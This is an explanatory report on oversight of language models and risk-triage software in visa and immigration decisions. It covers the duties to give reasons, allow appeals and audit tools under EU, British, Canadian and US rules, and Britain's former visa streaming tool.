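# Overseeing language models in visa and immigration decisions: reasons, appeals and audits

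## How a visa decision is made and where language models enter

A visa decision is an official ruling on whether a foreign national may travel to, enter or stay in a country for a stated purpose, such as a family visit, a degree or a job. An officer at a consulate or in an immigration department, who has the legal power to grant or refuse the application, makes the decision. Officers now use a good deal of software. Some of it applies fixed rules or sorts files, and some runs on language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text that write new text in reply to an instruction.

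The software does several jobs, and one product can do more than one of them. A triage tool sorts applications by risk or complexity before an officer sees them, which affects who looks at a file and how soon. It usually relies on methods older than language models. A summary tool is a language model that condenses an interview or file for the officer, which affects what the officer knows about the case. A drafting tool is a language model that writes text for the decision letter or the officer's notes, which affects what the applicant reads afterwards.

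### Why departments want the software

The main reason is volume. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the Canadian immigration department, finalized 2,690,350 applications and cases between January and August 2026, or about 11,000 a day including weekends, according to Campbell (2026) in *IRCC Finalizes Nearly 2.7 Million Applications in 2026*. On 30 April it had 2,153,900 applications in hand, about 922,700 of them outside its own service standards, according to Minks (2026) in *IRCC’s total application backlog drops to lowest level since July 2025*.

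Europe's application numbers are larger and have varied widely since 2019. Consulates of the Schengen countries, which issue a common short-stay visa, received 17 million applications in 2019, 7.5 million in 2022 and 11.7 million in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Visa applications reach 11.7 million in EU and Schengen associated countries* (2025). The 2025 total was nearly 12 million, according to Business Today's *Schengen visa data 2025* (2026). Hiring and training officers to match such large changes is hard, and software looks cheaper.

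Governments openly cite speed as a reason to use AI. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists shorter backlogs and processing times among the benefits of AI. In June 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers about an AI-driven overhaul of visa processing that would speed up approvals and cut paperwork, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), in 2018 Canada began using software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India because those countries sent so many, and it credited the system with making the eligibility check on simple files 87% faster.

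That figure measures speed on easy cases, not mistakes. Mistakes are a more pressing concern with a summary tool, because the officer saves time by reading less of the original file, and reading less also creates the risk of mistakes.

### Older tools and language models

The simplest older tool is an if-then rule. Canada's electronic travel authorisation runs on rules that officers wrote, and it can approve some applications with no officer involved, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. Other tools use machine learning to derive rules from past decisions. A risk score puts a person on a scale. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a "Hurricane Score" of one to five to estimate whether someone might abscond, until it retired the tool in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).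 Chinook is a display aid that lays out an applicant's data so Canadian officers can read it quickly. It contains no AI and makes no recommendations, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

These tools can do harm when a rule is wrong, a learned pattern repeats old prejudice, or a spreadsheet lacks a relevant column. But their outputs are labels, numbers or copies of what the applicant submitted, and an auditor can usually run the same file again and get the same result.

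A language model builds sentences piece by piece from what is statistically likely to come next, and nothing checks them against the file unless the designers add such a check. The text can therefore leave out a fact or give it a different slant. It can also include a fact or source that does not exist in the file or the world, an error often called a hallucination. An auditor has to compare the text with the file to find these errors.

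It can be hard to find out which sort of tool a department has. IRCC's public list of its tools covers automated approvals, triage, processing aids and text recognition, but no language model. Its briefing for the minister mentions automated "annotations" that summarise basic information on each client, which could be produced without a language model. In the same briefing, IRCC rules out using generative AI (the wider family that includes language models) to support decisions on applications, yet lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among its current uses. In early 2026, it also launched an internal chatbot for writing, editing, summarising and analysis.

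These statements are compatible if the summaries don't involve case files, or if the department regards summarising as clerical work outside the decision. IRCC's strategy suggests the second explanation, since it classes triaging applications, creating summaries and producing documents as low-risk "administrative tasks not part of the decision-making process". Following a single case shows how much can depend on those tasks.

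### One application, stage by stage

Suppose an engineer applies from abroad for a visitor visa to attend her sister's wedding in Canada. The stages below follow Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024), with some examples from the United States.

**Intake and completeness.** The applicant fills in a form and uploads her passport, bank statements, a letter from her employer and an invitation. IRCC checks whether anything is missing. According to Public Safety Canada, incomplete applications go back to the applicant; according to IRCC's *After you apply*, the department may refuse them. A language model can label the uploads, translate them and list anything missing. If it mislabels the employer's letter as a second invitation, it will wrongly report the letter as missing.

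Something similar may already happen in the United States with an older kind of machine learning. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides applications for immigration benefits, uses a classifier that tags uploaded evidence and determines which documents officers see first. According to *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, an alert from the law firm Cozen O'Connor, lawyers report requests for documents their clients had already filed, and the agency has published no error rate. These reports are anecdotal, and a clerk can overlook a document too. Such a mistake is now more serious, though, because since 5 August 2026 USCIS officers have had discretion to deny an application without first requesting the missing evidence (Pérez 2026, *New USCIS Rule*).

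**Triage.** Automated tools sort hundreds of thousands of Canadian temporary residence applications every year before an officer opens the file, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. These tools are of the older kind. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that, for some applications, they approve eligibility (whether the applicant meets the conditions) in routine cases and send the rest to officers, who also check admissibility (whether a security or criminal bar applies). A language model could also use free text in the sorting, such as the engineer's letter about a gap in her employment. It might label an unusual but honest account as an inconsistency. Nobody has refused her at that point, but her file may wait longer and then reach an officer who expects problems.

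**Reading the evidence.** An applicant's bank statement might show a large recent deposit, while a document further back in the file shows that the money came from the sale of a flat. A language model's summary that mentions the deposit but not the sale would be accurate but still point towards refusal. Omissions like this are harder to catch than inventions because the officer has to open the original to discover that something is missing. Cozen O'Connor notes that USCIS also uses an AI service to translate foreign documents into English almost instantly. A mistranslated job title would carry over into any summary based on the translation.

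**Interview.** Canada interviews visitor visa applicants only when an officer needs it. In *Are AI Consular Officers Our Future*, Hopper, a retired US consular officer, writes that an interview is a normal step for US visitor visas, and that the officer compares it with the form, security and law enforcement records, and past travel. A language model can translate, transcribe or summarise what the applicant says. If it drops a "not" or changes a date, a consistent account looks contradictory to the officer, and the applicant may never learn why. FedScoop found that ICE has used real-time machine translation in immigration interviews since June 2025, a year before the public inventory showed it in operation.

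A Canadian officer who still has a doubt about an application may send a procedural fairness letter, which sets out the concern so that the applicant can answer it before the decision. In one work permit case before Canada's Federal Court, the visa office had searched the internet and social media for the employer and looked up its telephone number. The officer concluded that the employer was not genuine and told the applicant so in a fairness letter. A language model could draft such a letter or summarize the reply, but if the draft misstates the officer's concern, the applicant will respond to the wrong one.

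A visa decision has few possible outcomes. For US nonimmigrant visas, Hopper lists issuance, refusal and extra security clearance, with minor variations. In Canada, no tool can refuse an application or recommend refusal, according to IRCC's briefing. This guards against automated refusals, but it does less to prevent an officer from refusing an application because a tool's summary was wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes the officer less likely to notice the error.

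**Letter.** A drafting tool can expand an officer's few words into full paragraphs, and can add facts that nobody found. Powell (2026) described one known example in the Jamaica Gleaner, a Canadian permanent residence refusal of February 2026. In that refusal, AI had invented the applicant's job duties, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a summary of the Toronto Star's reporting. For visas, the US State Department's StateChat helps consular staff interpret policy and draft communications, according to Mondaq's *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*, but this does not show that it writes refusals.

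The applicant can spot an invented fact only if the department shows it to her. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, Canada has sent the officer's decision note with most temporary residence refusals since July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since May 2026, though it may remove sensitive passages.

The note is part of what lawyers call reasons, the legally required explanation of a decision. The record is wider and includes everything that was before the decision-maker and can be put before a reviewing court. On an appeal, a tribunal can decide the merits again and substitute its own result. In judicial review, a court checks only whether the decision was lawful, fair and reasonable. If it was not, the court will normally send the case back for someone else to decide.

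The engineer can challenge the refusal through judicial review, but she first needs the Federal Court's permission, called leave. IRCC advises applicants to write on the court form that they have not received reasons, even if they have the officer's note. The Court can then request the complete reasons under Rule 9 of its immigration rules and check whether the department removed anything. The department can send only what it kept, so if the officer relied on a generated summary that nobody saved, the judge will see the bank statement and the refusal but not the summary.

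### Visas, permits and asylum claims

The engineer has less to lose than many applicants. She misses a wedding, but she can apply again. An in-country permit lets someone who already lives in a country stay on to work or study, and a person who is refused one can lose their job and home. Asylum claimants say they would be persecuted if they were sent back, so a wrong refusal can lead to their death.

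The evidence also differs by type of application. A visitor's file consists mostly of forms, financial records and travel history. A work permit often depends on whether an employer and a job are genuine, as in the Federal Court case. Asylum depends heavily on the claimant's own account. British asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Officers read them alongside country policy notes, which are government documents on conditions in the claimant's country.

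Applicants tend to have stronger rights to challenge a refusal when more is at stake, though those rights depend as much on the country as on the type of application. Asylum systems commonly let a refused claimant appeal to a tribunal that can re-examine the evidence. Someone refused a visitor visa to Canada can seek judicial review with the court's permission. EU law gives refused Schengen visa applicants a right of appeal, and each member state decides what form the appeal takes. US courts generally decline to review a consular officer's refusal.

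Most of the public evidence on language models comes from asylum and permanent residence. Besides the Canadian refusal, it mainly concerns two British asylum tools, one for summarising interviews and one for searching policy. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, reports in its investigation *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that all asylum caseworkers now have these tools. There is very little evidence on consular visas, and Hopper calls the future role of AI in consular work "largely unknown". Secrecy is probably part of the reason. Open Rights Group reports in *New report* that British officials routinely invoke national security to block or redact disclosures about AI in the immigration system.

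Language models can fail in visa cases in the same ways they fail in asylum and permanent residence cases. A model that can drop a fact from an asylum interview can also drop one from a bank statement, and a tool that invented job duties for a permanent residence applicant could do the same in a work permit file. However, error rates and time savings measured on long transcripts are a poor guide to how a model will perform on a short summary of a visitor's documents. Omissions should be rarer with a shorter file, but an officer who spends only minutes on it also has less chance of catching them, and the public evidence does not show which effect is larger. A consulate also cannot assume that a tribunal will correct its mistakes later.

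### Giving reasons, allowing challenge and auditing

Oversight of these tools consists of three duties, one of which is the duty to give reasons. Reasons help an applicant understand a refusal, so that she can fix a weak application or see that the officer relied on something false. The duty also requires the officer to have a reason before writing one down. Language models weaken this safeguard because they can write a fluent justification that the officer never formed.

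The duty to let applicants challenge a decision protects them against a mistake that has already happened. This protection depends on whether the stated reasons are true, the record is complete, and the applicant has the time and money to bring a challenge.

Many visitors will not challenge a refusal, because a new application costs less than a lawyer. The duty to audit protects them. Auditors test a tool before and during use, compare its output with the files it was based on, and look for differences between groups of applicants. They can find patterns that no single applicant could see, because each applicant has only their own decision letter.

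IRCC has accepted all three duties in the AI charter within the strategy, promising explainable systems, clear ways to challenge outcomes, and regular audits. But the charter is a policy, and the formal requirements depend on how the department classifies a tool. The department does not have to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, the Canadian government's questionnaire on a system's risks to the people it affects, for a tool that neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client.

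## Working out which rules apply to a tool

Canada's rules distinguish tools that make or recommend a decision from tools that do neither. European, British and American rules make similar distinctions, but word them differently and set the boundaries in different places. A department therefore can't know which duties apply to a tool until the tool has been classified, usually by the department itself or its supplier.

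### What the tool does and how much depends on it

A lawyer can start with what the tool produces about a named applicant. A tool decides when its output takes effect without an officer, as when Canada's electronic travel authorisation system approves a traveller. It recommends when its output, such as a risk score or a warning flag, points to a result. It prepares material when it gives the officer something to work from, such as a transcript, a sorted folder or a summary. The product's name doesn't settle which of these it does, since a "summary assistant" that lists an applicant's contradictions under a bold heading is close to recommending a refusal.

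The lawyer then has to find out from how officers behave how far the outcome depends on the tool's output. High agreement between officers and the tool doesn't prove dependence. Suppose officers refuse 95 of every 100 files that a tool flags. If other officers would refuse 94 of the same files without seeing the flag, the flag changes almost nothing. If they would refuse only 60, the flag is causing more than a third of the refusals. A department can run this comparison on old files before it deploys the tool. Logs of how often officers open the transcript behind a summary are easier to collect, but what they show is easier to dispute.

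Some tools look harmless only when considered on their own, so the lawyer should also check whether a tool's output feeds another tool and whether the tool evaluates the applicant as a person. The written classification should include the evidence for each answer. The lawyer should revisit the classification whenever the department changes the model, its instructions or how officers use it.

### The EU AI Act

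The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, which need risk management, accuracy testing, logs and human oversight, among other things. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control. It has four entries:

- polygraphs and similar tools
- assessing the risk a person poses, including the risk of irregular migration
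- assisting authorities in examining applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents

The entry on examining applications matters most for language models, because it covers tools that merely assist. The most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and the final version was due by the end of the year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The EU's courts will ultimately decide what the Act means.

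In the draft, the European Commission interprets assistance broadly, including early steps such as analysing an interview or country information if they are relevant to the merits. The Commission also says that having a human take the final decision has no effect on whether a tool's use falls under Annex III, because human involvement doesn't change what the tool is for. Human oversight is a duty that applies to high-risk tools.

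A tool on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class through Article 6(3). The provider, which can be the department itself if it builds the tool, must show that the tool does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of human work that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the matter
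- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of the general requirement that the tool must not materially influence the outcome. None of them exempts a tool that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. A tool that ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying is therefore always high-risk.

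Small design choices can change the result, as the Commission's examples show:

| Job | Can qualify for the exception | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Filing documents | Uses fixed folders, without ranking or omitting anything | Marks documents as more or less useful |
| Comparing statements | Highlights word-for-word differences | Labels differences as credibility concerns |
| Handling interviews | Transcribes, translates or summarises neutrally | Adds content, judges credibility or links statements to the law |
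| Finding law and guidance | Supplies general references | Evaluates the case or recommends a result |
| Editing a decision | Corrects grammar after the officer has decided | Formulates grounds that the officer did not state |

By these standards, the USCIS classifier that determines which documents officers see first would probably not qualify if an EU authority used it. Neither would a drafting tool designed to expand a few words from an officer into new grounds for refusal.

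The Commission assesses a product's modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision, so splitting up a product doesn't get around the rules either. In one of its examples, an AI model calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a simple rules engine applies those rates to named travellers. The model produces only statistics and the rules engine isn't AI, but together they flag individuals, so the combination is high-risk. A low-risk function also loses the exception if it is part of a single assistant that steers the eligibility analysis. A department that wants an exempt summariser therefore has a reason to keep it separate from its drafting and policy search tools.

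#### Special rules for migration

Article 14(5) of the Act requires a two-person check only for remote biometric identification, and the Act has no such rule for interview summaries. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive the check as disproportionate in migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement, according to the wording quoted by Blue Note Logic, a compliance software company.

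Article 49(4) matters more for text tools, because it limits who can find out about them. Providers must register high-risk systems in an EU database, along with tools they have exempted under Article 6(3), and public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems. In migration, these entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 49* page. Although the text refers to "high-risk" systems, it includes the registration duty for exempted ones, so it appears to cover both.

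The entries for migration tools are also shorter. Providers of exempted tools normally have to state which condition of Article 6(3) they rely on, but Article 49(4) omits this for migration tools, so an official who finds the entry won't know why the provider considers the tool exempt. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must still document its assessment before the tool goes into use, and national authorities can request the documentation.

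#### When the duties apply

The omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is a package of amendments to the AI Act, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most high-risk duties had been due to start six days later. Those for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not yet in place.

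Many government tools have even longer. A system that is already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A department could therefore launch a high-risk interview tool in November 2027 and use it until August 2030 without meeting the new duties. It isn't clear whether switching to a newer language model would count as a significant design change. (AI components of the EU's large shared databases, such as the Visa Information System, have a separate timetable.)

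The omnibus did not postpone the registration requirement in Article 49, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the requirement relies on classification rules that don't apply until December 2027. A cautious department would register its tools now.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Some limits on automation apply to EU departments before 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A visa refusal would be one such decision. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An immigration department would normally have to rely on the last exception and so need a specific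 law that authorises its decisions.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited the argument that the word "solely" exempts any tool whose output goes to an officer, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

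The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the national court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

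A visa risk score fits this reasoning well if a bad score almost always leads to refusal. But SCHUFA involved a contract and two separate organisations, whereas an immigration department may both calculate the score and make the decision. The gap in protection is then less of a concern, since the department should be able to explain its own score. Still, the Court's broad understanding of "decision" doesn't obviously depend on there being two organisations.

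The ruling is harder to apply to a summary, which has no single value that can be high or low. An applicant would have to show that something in the text, such as a line about inconsistent dates, nearly always led officers to refuse. One bad summary would not be enough to show this.

### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. These provisions took effect in February 2026.

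Under the new rules, an organisation can now take most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about these decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity, political opinions or sexual orientation. Asylum claims usually depend on such data.

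Under the British test, an officer who simply approves whatever the machine produces does not count as meaningful human involvement. But the test applies mainly to the person taking the final decision, while SCHUFA can also apply to an earlier step that effectively determines the result. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit. Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the government that runs the asylum tools can help define the test that applies to them.

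Britain has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The closest guidance for government departments is the AI Playbook for the UK Government, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025. It sets out ten principles, including lawful use, meaningful human control at the right stage, and proper assurance. The Playbook is policy, not legislation, so breaking one of its principles isn't automatically unlawful.

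The Playbook could still matter in court. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion the campaign group commissioned, argues that the Playbook sets standards for judging departments and is relevant to interpreting existing law. This is plausible, because English courts generally expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. However, a specific promise is easier to enforce than a general principle such as using "the right tools for the job". The opinion, which does not bind the courts, concludes that the Home Office is not following the Playbook in significant respects, or that there are serious concerns that it isn't.

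### Canada's power to automate and its impact levels

Section 186.1 of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act expressly allows automated systems to make decisions, as IRCC's briefing for the minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), explains. The Act doesn't limit this power to approvals, so IRCC's commitment that its tools will never refuse an application is a policy that a future government could change without amending the Act.

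The main limits come from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issues this directive to departments. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers. Departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before using such a system. Their answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels:

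| Level | Share of the maximum impact score | Likely impact |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse |
| IV | Above 75% | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

The duties increase with the level. Systems at Levels I and II can make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Peer review is required from Level II up. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board.

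Departments can lower a system's impact score by taking steps to reduce its risks. If they earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the score falls by 15%. This would move a system scoring 55% from Level III to Level II, where the directive does not require a human to make the final decision. An auditor should therefore check whether the department has taken the steps it claimed credit for.

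The directive exempts tools that neither make nor recommend a decision, but its definition makes it hard to say where that exemption ends. A summary does neither, but it can assist an officer's judgement. IRCC tells its minister that it assesses every automated system that supports officers' decisions, whether or not the system uses AI. But its AI strategy treats summaries as administrative work.

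The strategy's treatment of triage is also hard to follow. It calls triage administrative too, but puts "flagging straightforward, low-risk files" for faster decisions in the medium-risk category. In practice these could be the same activity. Anyone checking IRCC's classification would need to look at what a particular tool does, because the category names aren't enough to classify it.

### The US test of high-impact AI

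In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB is the part of the president's office that oversees federal agencies. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The output must do more than assist the decision, but the AI doesn't have to act alone.

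Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train its operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to seek review or appeal. They had until April 2026 to make existing tools comply or stop using them.

Agencies have considerable discretion, however. Their chief AI officers can determine that a use isn't high-impact even if OMB presumes it is, and they can waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and it gives applicants no rights they can enforce in court. Since US courts generally won't review consular refusals either, an applicant may be unable to get a judge to review a visa tool's misclassification or the refusal itself.

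### One interview summariser under four regimes

Suppose a company sells the same summariser to immigration departments in Germany, Britain, Canada and the United States. The tool turns a long interview transcript into two pages of neutral text, with links to the original passages. It doesn't recommend an outcome, and an officer makes every decision.

In Germany, the summariser falls under Annex III because it helps the authority examine an application. But it could qualify for the exception for preparatory tasks, since the European Commission gives neutral summaries as an example. It wouldn't be profiling applicants if it only reported what they said. The provider would still have to document why the exception applies and register the tool in the non-public database. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not apply unless officers treated something in the summaries as almost decisive.

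Errors complicate the German case, because a summariser that adds content that isn't in the applicant's statements falls outside the Commission's example. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, so a single accidental addition might not change it. But if tests show that the tool regularly invents content, the provider will struggle to maintain that it produces neutral summaries.

Britain has no high-risk category. The main question under data protection law is whether the officer's involvement is meaningful. It probably is if the officer checks the important passages in the transcript and forms an independent view, but it may not be if they copy the conclusion suggested by the summary. The Playbook applies either way.

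In Canada, the department should probably carry out an impact assessment under the directive's definition, because the summary assists the officer's judgement. A Level III rating is possible, since someone wrongly refused can lose their job and home. But under IRCC's approach, the department could class the summariser as an administrative tool and never calculate a score. Of the four countries, Canada has the widest gap between the wording of its rules and how a department may apply them.

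In the United States, whether a tool that summarizes interviews is high-impact depends on whether the officer deciding the case also conducted the interview. An officer who questioned the applicant in person can use the summary as a reminder, and it might not be a principal basis for the decision. If a different officer decides the case after reading only the summary, it is hard to see what else the principal basis could be. The same software could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another.

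Now suppose the company adds a box headed "possible inconsistencies". In Germany, the tool would lose the exception if the box treated differences as credibility concerns. In Britain, the box could amount to profiling, which is a factor in deciding whether human involvement was meaningful. The box would also make it harder for the Canadian department to call the tool administrative, and for the American one to deny that officers rely on it. Software updates can easily add a feature like this, so departments need to review the tool's classification before installing an update.

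### Does a tool that "only assists" escape regulation?

Departments have a reasonable case for lighter rules. An officer remains accountable for each refusal, and fully testing and documenting every clerical tool would take staff away from applications. Delay also harms applicants. Even the Open Rights Group opinion accepts that greater speed and efficiency are good aims and are becoming essential given the number of asylum claims.

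Departments can also design a tool to limit its influence on decisions. IRCC uses a tool that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of fraud and similar misuse and helps select applications for further checks. The officers who decide those applications don't see its output directly, which reduces the risk that they will refuse someone simply because a machine flagged the file. This is a much stronger safeguard than telling officers to ignore a warning on their screen, but it can't be used for summaries, which are useful only if the officer reads them.

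The critics' main argument, made in the Open Rights Group opinion, is that the two British asylum tools create new text instead of organising the existing material, and may filter out crucial information. Officials deciding asylum claims have to consider all the material facts. If a summary leaves one out and the official doesn't read the transcript, the tool has affected the decision even though it made no recommendation.

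This argument also exposes a weakness in the European Commission's draft. A filing tool qualifies for the exception only if it omits nothing, yet a neutral summary can qualify even though every summary omits something. The Commission also says that a preparatory task should have very little effect on the later assessment. This is easiest to reconcile with allowing summaries if officers use them to find passages in the transcript. If officers read the summary instead of the transcript, the case for the exception is weak.

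That is a problem for departments that justify summarisers by the time they save. Officers may save some of that time by finding passages faster, which is consistent with a preparatory role. But if they save most of it by not reading the transcript, they are relying heavily on the summary. A department should not cite large time savings to its finance ministry and then tell regulators that the tool has almost no influence, unless it can show where the savings come from.

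A tool is therefore not generally exempt from regulation just because it is assistive. The AI Act expressly covers tools that assist with applications, and so does the definition in Canada's directive. In Britain and the United States, an assistive tool can fall below the thresholds of the specific rules on automation and AI, but general law still applies. In Britain, for example, departments remain bound by equality, human rights and data protection law, and by the ordinary principles of public law.

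If a department believes officers don't depend on a tool, it can exempt the tool from additional duties such as testing, monitoring and impact assessment. Those duties would also produce the evidence needed to check that belief, so once the tool is exempt, the department has no obligation to find out whether the belief is true.

For this reason, a department should compare officers' decisions with and without the tool before it claims an exemption. It should also look for differences between groups of applicants. In the EU, the omnibus makes this easier by extending the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, including in tools that aren't high-risk. Such use must be strictly necessary and subject to safeguards, and the change doesn't create a duty to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

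## Sorting applications by risk

A triage tool can change who gets a visa even when officers make every decision. It affects how closely an officer examines a file, how long the applicant waits and what the officer expects to find.

Closer examination produces more refusals even when the applicants are no worse, because extra checks find more real problems and more harmless discrepancies that look like problems. An officer with five minutes reads the form and glances at the bank statement, while one with twenty can also phone the employer. The officer may learn from the call that the applicant invented the job, or may just reach a receptionist who has never heard of her.

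A delay can be as harmful as a refusal because many visits are tied to a date. If the engineer's visa arrives a week after her sister's wedding, she will have missed the wedding. The label can also affect an officer's judgment, because much of the evidence in a visitor's file is ambiguous. A large recent deposit could come from the sale of a flat, or from a cousin who lent the money to make the account look healthy. An officer who has just seen a high-risk label is more likely to suspect a loan.

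### Britain's streaming tool

The best-documented case is the streaming tool that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used on visa applications from 2015 to 2020. It rated each application red, amber or green, for high, medium or low risk. By 2018 it was an Access database that added up scores, according to Bolt (2020) in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*. The scores covered the applicant's nationality, immigration abuses by similar applicants over the previous 12 months, and details such as occupation, sponsor, age and travel history. Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI).

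ICIBI's earlier report, *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, gives the most useful figures. The table shows visitor applications at the Croydon office in January and February 2017 and the number of decisions managers expected from an officer each day. The last column assumes a working day of 7.4 hours.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target | Time per decision |
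|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 | About 6 minutes |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 | About 13 minutes |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 | About 18 minutes |

Officers refused applications rated red 14 times as often as those rated green. That gap alone doesn't show how much the ratings influenced officers, since they might have refused many of the same applications without seeing a rating.

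Other evidence is mixed. Officers granted almost half of the red applications, so they didn't treat red as an order to refuse. For settlement visas, which cover people such as spouses who are moving to Britain, Croydon granted 72.22% of red applications and only 62.5% of amber ones, the reverse of what the ratings predicted. (ICIBI gave no totals for these, so there may have been few applications.) But when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify those decisions. ICIBI warned of confirmation bias, in which an officer looks for evidence that fits the rating and gives too little weight to evidence that doesn't.

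The office's own checking rules also encouraged officers to agree with the rating. When Bolt inspected, an officer needed a manager's approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one without any adverse information or extra checks. Agreeing with the rating needed no such approval, so it was easier for someone trying to finish 25 decisions in a day. It also meant less work for managers. Croydon's officers had departed from the rating more than 3,600 times in those two months of 2017, when the office had five managers to check their work, which is about 18 cases per manager every working day.

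By August 2019, officers were granting 99.5% of green visitor applications from Africa and 55% of red ones. Bolt watched an officer examine the evidence for two linked red applications and grant them, and was satisfied that red files got individual attention. Bolt was less sure that green files did, given the daily targets and the near-total approval rate. A department that checks only whether high-risk applicants get a fair hearing will miss careless approvals of low-risk applications, which applicants won't complain about.

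#### The 2020 legal challenge

In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, sought judicial review of the tool with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. JCWI argued that it was irrational and discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Foxglove said the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that automatically received a red rating, the legal information service EIN reported. JCWI's barristers said applicants with "suspect" nationalities faced more scepticism and longer waits, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020).

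On 4 August, before the hearing, the Home Office announced that it would stop using the tool from 7 August, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Its lawyers promised that the redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but wrote that the home secretary did not accept the allegations, as Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reported.

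No court therefore ruled on whether the tool was lawful, and a ruling could have gone either way. British equality law lets a minister authorise officials to treat applicants differently because of their nationality. Such an authorisation was in force while the Home Office used the tool, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023). The dispute would have been partly about whether the tool stayed within that authorisation.

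### What replaced the British tool, and the Dutch system

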